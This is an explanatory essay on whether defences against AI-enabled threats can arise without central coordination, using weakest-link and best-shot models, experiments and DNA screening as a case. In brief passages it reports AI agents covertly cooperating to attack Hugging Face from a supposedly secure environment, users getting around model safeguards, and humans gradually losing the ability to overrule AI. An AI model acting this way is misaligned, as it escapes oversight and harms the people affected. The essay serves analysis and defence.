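# Can Society's Defences Against AI Threats Emerge Without Central Coordination?

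## AI-enabled threats, resilience and kinds of coordination

An AI-enabled threat is a harm that artificial intelligence makes possible, cheaper, faster or larger, whether a person directs the AI or it acts on its own. Companies, governments, public bodies and individuals are already responding to such threats, mostly without a common plan. Banks tighten payment checks, software makers repair flaws, health ministries pay for disease surveillance, and people learn to distrust familiar voices on the telephone. Emergent defence is the protection that results from many such separate decisions, with no body directing them all. Under central coordination, one body sets the plan for the others and can make them follow it. People disagree about how much emergent defence can achieve and against which threats, partly because they use the words "resilience" and "coordination" loosely.

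### The threats

Attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws in software. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, reported that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities discovered in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. It also reported that AI systems outscore PhD-level experts on some tests of biochemical skill relevant to misuse, and that users can consistently get around the systems' safeguards. In biology, the fear is that a person with little training could make a pathogen or a toxin with AI's help.

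Fraud and deception are more familiar threats. Criminals use AI-generated text, voices and images to scam and blackmail people, and to make sexual imagery of others without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which over 100 experts contributed, found that these harms are well documented but found little systematic data on how common they are.

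AI systems also sometimes act outside their instructions. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from an internal OpenAI environment that was supposed to be secure. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents communicated and collaborated before the attack.

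*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sketches how humans could slowly lose influence even without a criminal or a rogue AI. If AI seems to make better or cheaper decisions, one institution after another hands decisions over to it on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. The work becomes harder for people to check, so they turn to AI auditors as well, and eventually nobody can overrule the AI systems.

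### Resilience, and how much of it there is

Bengio and colleagues, in the International AI Safety Report, define resilience as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and other harm. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock before it comes. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal life afterwards, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. Their examples draw on experience with threats that did not involve AI:

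| Threat | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Screening of DNA orders and of customers | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Stronger international biosecurity rules |
| Cyberattack | Multi-factor authentication; regular searches for weaknesses | Isolation of infected systems while backups run | Rebuilding from offline copies without paying a ransom | Incentives for security; incident reports to qualified bodies |
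| Synthetic media, fraud and manipulation | Media literacy; disclosure of synthetic content | Real-time detection and labelling | Corrections and notices to the public | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |

They judge current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI-enabled harm. A measure that suits one language, region or income level also may not suit another.

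Funding is also short, though it is hard to tell by how much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded grants of up to £200,000 each and at most £4 million altogether, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund of $2 million. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has pledged a far larger sum of $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortfall to incentives, because the benefits of resilience spread so widely that each party tends to invest less than would be best for society as a whole.

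One party's recovery can also depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Even an airport operator that had prepared perfectly would have had the same problem.

By July 2026 the Singapore Consensus had made societal resilience a fourth pillar of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, system development and control, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents had shown prevention alone to be insufficient. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri et al., 2026) uses the concept but warns that it can become an empty buzzword that treats the technology's course as inevitable and leaves the people downstream to adjust. That worry seems fair, because even if separate responses do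 add up to protection, the people who bear the burden of providing it may not be the ones who should. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025), which proposes ways to measure resilience, notes a tension within the concept between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adaptation, which may require replacing part of it.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation more exactly. They describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and a wider impact follows. Society can intervene before any of these steps. Interventions on development and diffusion change the capability or limit who gets it. They include nonproliferation, the attempt to keep a dangerous capability out of most hands. Adaptation covers the later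 steps. It reduces the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion without restricting the capability, much as flood walls reduce the harm from climate change without cutting emissions. Adaptation takes three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or costlier, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact.

Their case for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of training models. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020 by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed. Overseeing every developer gets harder as their number grows, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)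 can often strip out its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses to discuss virology, for example, cannot help a medical student learn it. This evidence shows that relying on restriction alone will get harder, but not that adaptation works, and Bernardi and colleagues explicitly make no claim for the merits of the measures they list.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. Suppose the criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider impact comes when a foreign state buys the stolen designs and either copies the weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

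The company can help avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can deter it by punishing those it catches. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion essay, adds visible enforcement of the relevant laws and better technical detection of misuse. To defend itself, the company trains staff to recognise such messages, installs tools that flag suspect ones, and limits access to the most sensitive files to very few people, who also need a colleague's approval. Remedies apply when all of this has failed. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it bought. Governments can discourage engineers from working for the foreign buyer, because stolen documents are often of little use without people who know the unwritten parts. Where the thief wants money instead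 of weapons designs, the essay suggests insurance or compensation for the victims.

No single party does everything on this list. The employer guards its staff directory, email providers improve their filters, police and courts threaten punishment, and an insurer spreads the loss. Most of them can act without instructions from the others, which makes spear phishing a favourable case for emergent defence. But the remedies differ considerably in what they repair. Compensation can cover all or nearly all of a scam victim's loss, but it can't recover the designs taken from the arms manufacturer.

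Adaptation also has to continue, since both AI and its misusers change. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then implement the responses and measure how well they work. In the phishing case, a company might notice that AI-written messages are fooling its staff, weigh a new filter against more training, adopt one of them and count how many messages still succeed. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can carry out this cycle well. The safety report's definition is broader and on the whole more useful, because it also covers a hospital that uses a generator to absorb a power cut but learns nothing from it.

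The cycle can stall even when the danger is well understood. Serious measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely known. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and, for some problems, poor coordination between countries. Road deaths, by contrast, began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The companion essay credits crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags, as well as speed limits, safety campaigns and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. Carmakers, drivers and legislators all contributed, so the example does not show how much of this would have happened without deliberate policy. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that adaptation arises spontaneously to some extent but usually benefits from planning.

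### A scale of coordination

*Coordination in the History of Economics* uses grammar to distinguish two senses of "coordinate". An interior designer coordinates colours and patterns, arranging them to suit one person's eye. Drivers in Japan coordinate with one another by keeping to the left, without needing anyone to arrange them. Much of the argument about central direction mixes these senses, so it helps to list the kinds of coordination from loosest to tightest.

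Independent action requires the least coordination. For example, a firm keeps offline copies of its data to rebuild after an attack, and the copies work whether or not other firms do the same.

The next kind of coordination is mutual adjustment, in which each party responds to what others do, through prices, law or habit. The classic account of prices is the economist Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). In its example, tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users use less tin without knowing the cause. The relevant knowledge is scattered, much of it concerns particular times and places, and no central board could collect it fast enough to act on it.

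Politics can work in a similar way. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, described "partisan mutual adjustment", in which decision-makers who share neither goals nor a common view of the problem adapt to one another by ignoring, deferring, bargaining or obstructing, and coordination is a by-product. In Lindblom's example, officials plan a big road programme without considering toll-road owners or churches. The toll-road authorities object when the plan reaches Congress, and the churches react years later, when too many people are out driving on Sundays. A value that one party neglects can still be protected if another party takes it up. But Lindblom conceded that sometimes no one acts on a neglected value for a decade. A delay that long is much less tolerable for a flaw in a hospital's software than for church attendance. Lindblom also presented the virtues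 of the process as hypotheses that called for research.

Voluntary bodies and shared infrastructure involve more deliberate cooperation. Competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data, and the Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) proposes the same for serious AI incidents. No one commands the companies, but they have to agree on what to report and where to send it.

Polycentric governance has many independent centres of decision that adjust to one another under some shared rules. A large American city region is the textbook case. Federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts each govern part of it, but the region has no government of its own (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, 1961). International AI policy looks rather similar. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that no body has the capacity or authority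 to coordinate the many initiatives, and treats this as a possible strength.

Central command is the tightest form of coordination, which Hayek called direction "according to one unified plan". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small-scale version in which a single organisation deploys every AI agent in a system and alone decides which rules to enforce. To command a whole society's defences, a central body would need the same authority over parties it does not own.

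Close coordination is possible without a central coordinator, as the tin market and the pooled accident data show. Hayek stressed that the dispute over planning was about whether one authority or many people should do it, not about whether to plan at all. A lack of central coordination is also compatible with extensive government, which can be divided among cities, counties and states that each levy taxes. The spear-phishing defences, for example, rely on criminal law and courts and would be weaker without them.

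The same rule can sit at different points on the scale. A law that binds every bank in one country is central coordination for those banks, but globally it is one government's separate decision among nearly two hundred. Whether a defence counts as "emergent" therefore depends on whose decisions are in question. A general rule also differs from a plan, in the way that a speed limit constrains every driver but leaves them free to choose where to go.

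### Three claims and three tests

People who say that society can defend itself without central coordination may mean only that distributed responses help. Or they may be making a stronger claim, that these responses are enough for most AI-enabled threats or even for all of them.

The modest claim that distributed responses help is easy to accept, since one good case is enough to establish it, and much of the writing on resilience requires no stronger claim. Simons and colleagues, for instance, assume that many companies can build societal resilience whatever central rules apply to the leading AI developers. They use this assumption as a starting point for their method of assessing companies, and it does not imply that the companies' efforts would be enough.

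It is harder to show that defences against most AI threats can emerge without central coordination. The Singapore Consensus notes that researchers had foreseen some prominent AI incidents of the previous year and had known for years how to mitigate them, yet market incentives alone did not prevent them. This is evidence against relying on the market by itself, but weaker evidence against voluntary bodies or mutual adjustment backed by liability law. Counting threats can also mislead because they differ so much in size. A society could handle nine threats out of ten and still suffer nearly all of its losses from the tenth. A single threat that defeats every distributed response would refute the claim that such defences can emerge against all threats.

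Whether distributed responses suffice against a particular threat depends on three things, one of which is whether the harm stays bounded. The adaptation cycle works by learning from failure, so some people and institutions must still be able to act on the lesson after each failure. After fraud, they normally can. Bernardi and colleagues warn that other risks may cause permanent damage if a harmful process goes unchecked even temporarily. A slow loss of influence to AI decision-makers might be one of these, with no single event to prompt a response.

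Society also has to recover from one shock before the next arrives. A response that takes five years is fast enough if the danger returns every twenty years, but far too slow if it returns every month. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to be especially hard with AI, which may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with the old ones.

The remaining test is whether defences protect those least able to defend themselves. In the spear-phishing example, an arms manufacturer can afford training, filters and decoy documents, but a village clinic with two computers probably cannot, and criminals can send it phishing emails just as easily.

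## How separate efforts combine: total effort, weakest link and best shot

A criminal who breaks into the village clinic's two computers may find only the clinic's own money and files. The clinic bears that loss, and its neighbours are as safe as before. But if the computers also hold a password for the regional hospital's network, the clinic's poor defences can waste much of what the hospital has spent on its own. Knowing how separate parties' efforts combine therefore helps in judging whether they will make enough effort.

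In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the supply of a public good sometimes depends only on the smallest contribution, and sometimes only on the largest. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it, and economists had usually assumed that its supply is the sum of what the members contribute. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) retells the story that accompanied Hirshleifer's argument. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The dikes are connected, so if the weakest one breaks, the whole island floods, however high the others are.

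Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city under attack. If the strength of the city wall depends on the combined work of all its builders, protection depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and the attackers climb over at the lowest point, protection depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the best shot. Many real systems mix these. In a software company, whether flaws get in may depend on the most careless programmer, while finding them depends on the combined work of all the testers.

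### A hospital and a clinic

In Varian's model, each party i chooses an amount of effort xᵢ. A unit of effort costs the party cᵢ, and the party gains vᵢ if the system keeps working. The probability that it works is P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. P rises with F, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. The party's expected gain is then

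P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Parties that each choose their own effort may settle in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their effort while the others keep theirs the same. Varian compares this with the social optimum, the efforts that maximize the parties' total gains. A coordinator who knew everyone's costs and benefits would choose the optimum, so the difference in total gains between the two is the most that coordination could add.

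Suppose the hospital and the clinic share a records system that works with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), where F is their combined effort. The system always fails with no effort, and works with a probability of 63 per cent at one unit, 86 per cent at two and 95 per cent at three. A working system is worth 10 to the hospital and 5 to the clinic, and each unit of effort costs whichever of them makes it 1. The slope of P is e^(−F), so a little more effort is worth 10e^(−F) per unit to the hospital. On its own, the hospital would add effort until this value fell to the cost of 1, at F = ln 10, or about 2.30 units, which makes the system 90 per cent reliable. The clinic on its own would stop where 5e^(−F) = 1, at F = ln 5, or about 1.61 units, which makes the system 80 per cent reliable.

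If efforts add up, the hospital supplies all the protection, 2.30 units. More protection is then worth only 5 × 1/10 = 0.5 per unit to the clinic, which is less than it costs, so the clinic supplies nothing. Economists call this free riding. No other combination is stable. If the clinic alone supplied its 1.61 units, more protection would still be worth 10 × 1/5 = 2 per unit to the hospital, so the hospital would add some and the clinic would then cut back. For the two together, more protection is worth 15e^(−F) per unit, so the best total is ln 15, or 2.71 units, which gives a reliability of 93.3 per cent. The hospital supplies less than this because it ignores the clinic's benefit.

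Free riding can also leave the work to the party with higher costs. If effort cost the hospital 1.5 per unit instead of 1, the hospital would still do all the work because its ratio of benefit to cost would still be higher than the clinic's. Yet the clinic could do the same work for a third less.

With a weakest link, neither the clinic nor the hospital can free ride, because reliability depends on whichever makes less effort. Suppose both make the same effort x. If one did more alone, it would spend money without raising reliability. If it did less, it would save 1 per unit but lose vᵢe^(−x) per unit in protection. The clinic does not gain by cutting its effort as long as 5e^(−x) is at least 1, which is true up to x = ln 5. The hospital's limit is higher, at ln 10. Any common effort from 0 to ln 5 is therefore an equilibrium. The best of these gives a reliability of 80 per cent, and the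 worst is no effort by either. Raising the common effort costs 2 per unit in total and adds 15e^(−x) per unit in protection, so the optimum is where these are equal, at x = ln 7.5, or 2.01 units, which gives a reliability of 86.7 per cent.

Going that far would slightly reduce the clinic's expected gain, from 2.39 to 2.32, but raise the hospital's from 6.39 to 6.65. The hospital could therefore pay the clinic to do more, leaving both better off. They would have to negotiate a deal, but could do so without anyone directing them.

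With a best shot, only the larger effort counts. In one equilibrium the hospital supplies 2.30 units and the clinic nothing, for a reliability of 90 per cent. Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to total effort and gives only this outcome, but these numbers also allow a second equilibrium, in which the clinic supplies 1.61 units and the hospital nothing, for a reliability of 80 per cent. The hospital would like higher reliability. If efforts added up, it could add 0.69 units to the clinic's work and gain 1. With a best shot it would have to supply all 2.30 units itself for the same gain, so it accepts 80 per cent. It would take over only if a working system were worth about 20 to it. At the optimum, one party supplies ln 15 units and reliability is 93.3 per cent, as with total effort.

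Reliability alone gives a poor idea of what coordination is worth, because effort has a cost too. The joint gain is what protection is worth to the two parties minus what they spend on it:

| How efforts combine | Reliability with separate decisions | Reliability at the optimum | Joint gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90% | 93.3% | 0.09 out of 11.29 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 80% | 86.7% | 0.19 out of 8.97 |
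| Weakest link, neither acts | 0% | 86.7% | All of 8.97 |
| Best shot, hospital acts | 90% | 93.3% | 0.09 out of 11.29 |
| Best shot, clinic acts | 80% | 93.3% | 0.90 out of 11.29 |

These two parties lose less than 1 per cent of what they could have had through ordinary free riding, but they can lose all of it by settling in a bad equilibrium. The free-riding losses are small partly because of the numbers chosen, and they grow when more parties share the benefit.

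It also matters whether one party can see what the other has done before it chooses. If the hospital commits first under total effort, it does better by supplying nothing, because the clinic will then supply its 1.61 units. The hospital gains 8 instead of 6.70, and reliability drops from 90 to 80 per cent. With a weakest link, the first mover knows that the other will match any effort up to its own limit, so the two reach 80 per cent and avoid all the worse equilibria. Public promises about security may therefore help where the weakest link counts, but lead others to do less where efforts add up.

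### Larger numbers

Most AI-enabled threats involve far more than two parties. When protection depends on total effort, more parties do not necessarily provide more of it. If ten hospitals each value a system at 10, together they still contribute only ln 10 units of effort, which gives 90 per cent reliability, because each considers only its own benefit. The optimum for all ten is ln 100 units, which would give 99 per cent.

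When security depends on the weakest link, ten identical hospitals need no coordinator, provided they settle on the best equilibrium. Each then bears a tenth of the cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so the level of protection that is best for each hospital is also best for the group. But real parties differ, and a larger group is more likely to include parties with unusually low or unusually high protection costs. Varian shows that the party with the lowest costs determines reliability when efforts add up, while the party with the highest costs determines it when the weakest link counts. Growth therefore makes total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less so.

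Chance has a similar effect even when everyone takes equal care. Suppose that each of n parties has a probability p of a breach in a given year, that the breaches are independent, and that one breach is enough to harm everybody. All n parties escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 parties and an independent 1 per cent risk for each, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. With ten parties it is just under 10 per cent, and with a thousand a breach is practically certain. To bring the figure for 100 parties down to 1 per cent, each would have to reduce its risk to about 1 in 10,000.

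The formula also works when parties have different levels of risk. If 99 careful parties each have a 0.1 per cent risk of a breach and one careless party has a 50 per cent risk, the chance of at least one breach is 55 per cent. Halving the risk of every careful party lowers that chance only to 52 per cent, while halving the careless party's risk lowers it to 32 per cent. Helping the worst protected can therefore achieve far more than urging everyone to try harder.

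The same arithmetic favours the defenders when only the best shot counts. If 100 laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63 per cent. Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but parties that rely on the same supplier may all be breached at once, and laboratories that pursue the same idea may all fail.

### What people do in experiments

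When protection depends on the weakest link, nobody can free ride, and up to a point everybody prefers that all parties make more effort. Varian, like Hirshleifer, therefore expected the parties to reach the best equilibrium. Experiments support this mainly for very small groups.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) used two-player games to compare all three ways of combining contributions. Theory predicts the least free riding with a weakest link and the most with a best shot. The results strongly supported this prediction when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the efficient outcome.

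*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes a best-shot game in which the larger contribution determined a benefit that both players received. A player who had to act alone did best by contributing $3.28, which brought each player $3.70 and left the contributor with a gain of 42 cents. The first mover did best by contributing nothing and leaving the other to pay, and this is more or less what happened. Prasnikar and Roth ran a variation in 1992 in which each person kept the same role for ten matches. When the players knew that they all faced the same payoffs, first movers contributed nothing in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, one player usually still paid the whole $3.28, but in over half of those matches it was the first mover. In both cases one player made the whole contribution, but which one depended partly on what they knew about each other, much as either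 the hospital or the clinic may end up doing everything.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested larger groups in 1990. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. In groups of 14 to 16, students at Texas A&M University each chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest number, and the group played again.

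Everyone's best outcome was obvious, and nobody could gain by departing from it alone, but the students' first choices varied widely and then fell fast. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of them were choosing 1. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 at once and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round, which shows that the students had understood the game. Once effort had a cost again, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds.

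Pairs did much better with exactly the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices drifted with no clear trend. The rule for combining efforts also mattered. One careless player can lower a group's minimum but can hardly change its median, and in other experiments by the same researchers, where payoffs depended on median effort, groups of nine settled at whatever level the median started at.

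Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what other people will do even when everyone knows the rules and wants the same result. A simplified version of the game, in which players can choose only 7 or 1, shows why group size matters. Choosing 1 always earns 70 cents. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and 10 cents if they don't, so it earns more on average only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50 per cent. In a pair, the other player need only be slightly more likely than not to choose 7, but in a group of 16 whose members choose independently, each of the 15 others must be more than 95 per cent likely to do so.

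The good results for pairs and the bad ones for large groups are therefore compatible. Cartwright and colleagues report that groups of three also do fairly well, but that contributions typically collapse in groups of four or more. In their own experiment, they tried to improve results in groups of four by having one player choose first and in public. Some of these groups did well because the leader picked a high number and the others followed. Most remained inefficient, and Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers. It made no difference whether the leaders had volunteered or were picked at random.

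Other researchers have had some success by letting players talk beforehand, raising the rewards temporarily or letting players choose whether to take part. But conversation is difficult in a large group, and several of the remedies work only if everyone can see everyone else's contribution. That is seldom possible in security, where a company may learn of a partner's poor defences only after a breach.

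Experiments with students playing for about a dollar a round are an imperfect guide to how hospitals and banks behave. Organisations can inspect their partners, sign contracts and refuse to connect to anyone who falls short, and the students could do none of these. The experiments are better evidence about what happens without such arrangements. In that situation, a common interest in safety is not enough to make a large group safe if each member's effort is worthless unless all the others make it too. This does not mean central command is needed, because contracts and inspections are forms of mutual adjustment or voluntary cooperation.

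### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are a real example of a weakest-link problem. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text and receives the molecule by post. Nearly all customers have ordinary scientific purposes, but someone might order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Several manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for both checks, though no government required them to. The consortium has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make synthetic genes.

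That share is less reassuring than it would be if protection depended on total effort, because a customer with bad intentions needs only one willing supplier and can go straight to the companies outside the consortium. Those companies may even gain business by not screening, since the checks cost money and delay orders. The hospital and the clinic, by contrast, don't profit from being the weak point. The likely victims of a misused order are also mostly strangers to the company that filled it.

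A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt tested the system with the FBI's approval and made the result public in 2024. The group sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people. Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped the fragments. Selling them was legal, and no single fragment was dangerous in itself. But only two suppliers refused, so the typical supplier was almost as easy to deceive as the worst one, and a few careless firms can't have been the whole problem.

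Better screening at most companies would have helped less than one might expect. Suppose each of the 38 suppliers independently catches 90 per cent of disguised orders. A customer who tries them all still has a 98 per cent chance of finding one that ships. Even if each supplier catches 99 per cent, the chance is 32 per cent. This calculation assumes that a customer can fail repeatedly without consequences. If a supplier that catches a suspicious order warns the others and the police, each attempt becomes risky, and a single alert company can protect the rest. Sharing information turns part of a weakest-link problem into a best-shot problem. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for suppliers to share data on potentially malicious customers.

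Software can have the same effect, as a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025 suggests. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to rewrite 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, aiming to change each sequence so much that screening programs might not recognise it while preserving the protein's structure and possibly its function. They produced more than 70,000 variants, all only on a computer, and the programs missed many. Before publishing, they worked with makers of screening software on a fix. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to still work.

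One team found the flaw, a few others helped to repair it, and every supplier that used the updated software benefited, including companies with no experts. Developing screening software is therefore a best-shot problem, and a voluntary network of capable people may be enough to solve it. But the repair doesn't help at suppliers that don't screen or don't install the update. It also leaves about 3 in 100 of the most worrying variants undetected, and no one established in a laboratory which variants would do harm.

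Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which recipients of federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states had yet to approve. At the end of 2025, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law requiring every supplier to screen.

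Rules that require funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders bind honest buyers, not dangerous ones, but they may still help because suppliers that refuse to screen lose the honest buyers' business. A law covering all suppliers in a country would raise the minimum standard there, but buyers could still order from abroad, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA in-house. Governments could respond by refusing imports from suppliers that don't screen and requiring the machines to check sequences. Such measures could spread from one large market to another without a world authority, although each country left out would remain a possible source of unscreened DNA.

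### How much AI helps the attacker

Screening matters more if AI makes the rest of an attack easier. Varian has a simple model of the contest between defender and attacker, in which reliability depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to try as hard as it can and the attacks continue. Lowering the attacker's costs can therefore turn successful deterrence into a permanent struggle, even if the defender is as careful as before.

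The tests in which AI systems outscore experts on biological questions suggest that biological attacks may be getting easier, but answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Both groups attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the whole set, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

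These percentages correspond to only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, though anything from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times was plausible. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. It is good evidence that AI had not yet made laboratory work easy for beginners, but much weaker evidence about newer models or people with some training.

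Completion rates are also low because the attacker has a weakest link. A person who needs to succeed at five separate steps, with an even chance at each, completes all five only about 3 per cent of the time. Because the attacker needs every step, society can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Different layers of defence thus combine by best shot, even if the suppliers within the DNA screening layer combine by weakest link. An attack that gets past a careless supplier may still fail in the laboratory, or doctors may detect the outbreak early and contain it.

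### Sorting the threats

Efforts to withhold dangerous capabilities also depend on the weakest link, since a criminal needs only one suitable model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safeguards at the leading developers work largely because those developers' models stay ahead of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. That lead can shrink without new training. A model may do better if its user lets it use more computing time on each answer. With one such technique, a small open-weight Qwen model performed on a par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Users can also improve a model by connecting it to tools and other software, and others can freely copy a successful arrangement once it is published. As more models become good enough for a harmful task, the number of links grows, with the effect described by the formula for n parties.

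Goemans and colleagues also discuss risks that no test of a single model would reveal. One is monoculture, in which many people and institutions depend on the same model and so share its flaws. Another is cascading failure, in which AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets amplify a small error by reacting to one another. Monoculture fits none of Hirshleifer's categories well, because one supplier's effort affects everybody and the users can add little to it.

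The table sorts these and other threats by the defence in question, since a single threat often calls for several defences that combine differently.

| Threat | Defence | How efforts combine | Prospects for separate efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams against individuals | Personal caution | Hardly at all: each person mainly protects themselves | Help immediately, but leave the least able exposed |
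| Spear phishing against an organisation | Staff who recognise false messages | Weakest link, unless limits on access contain a mistake | Good if the employer limits what one mistake can expose |
| Flaws in widely used software | Finding and repairing them | Best shot for a given flaw; total effort for the search as a whole | Good if someone able has a reason to act |
| Flaws in widely used software | Installing the repair | Weakest link where one machine opens a network | Poor where some owners lack money or staff |
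| Misuse of synthetic DNA | Improving the screening software | Best shot | Good, as the repair of 2025 suggests |
| Misuse of synthetic DNA | Screening every order | Weakest link among suppliers | Poor without common rules or shared warnings |
| Epidemics, natural or deliberate | Developing a vaccine | Best shot | Good if someone will pay for it |
| Epidemics, natural or deliberate | Slowing the spread | Mostly total effort | Useful, but probably less than the optimum |
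| Epidemics, natural or deliberate | Eradicating the disease | Weakest link among countries | Poor without help for the countries least able to act |
| Deceptive synthetic media | Detection, labelling and correction | Mostly total effort | Useful, but some parties will free ride |
| Spread of dangerous AI capabilities | Restricting access to models | Weakest link among developers | Poor, and worse as capable models multiply |
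| Flaw in a model that many depend on | The supplier's own testing | One party's effort decides | Depend on the supplier and on whether users have alternatives |
| Cascading failures among AI agents | Preventing the first error | Weakest link | Poor in large, closely connected systems |
| Cascading failures among AI agents | Stopping the spread | Best shot if one safeguard can halt it; otherwise total effort | Better if operators can disconnect quickly |
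| Hostile superintelligent AI | Preventing any developer from losing control | Weakest link if one failure can harm everyone | Poor if the first failure may be the last |

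## Why each party protects itself less than others need, and how liability changes that

A party that protects itself often protects others too, but it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. The benefit to others is an externality, an effect that the party has no financial reason to consider. For the hospital and the clinic, the resulting loss was small. The problem is worse when a neighbour's carelessness makes a party's precautions less useful, because one party's neglect then gives the next a reason to neglect protection too.

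### Losses that arrive through a neighbour

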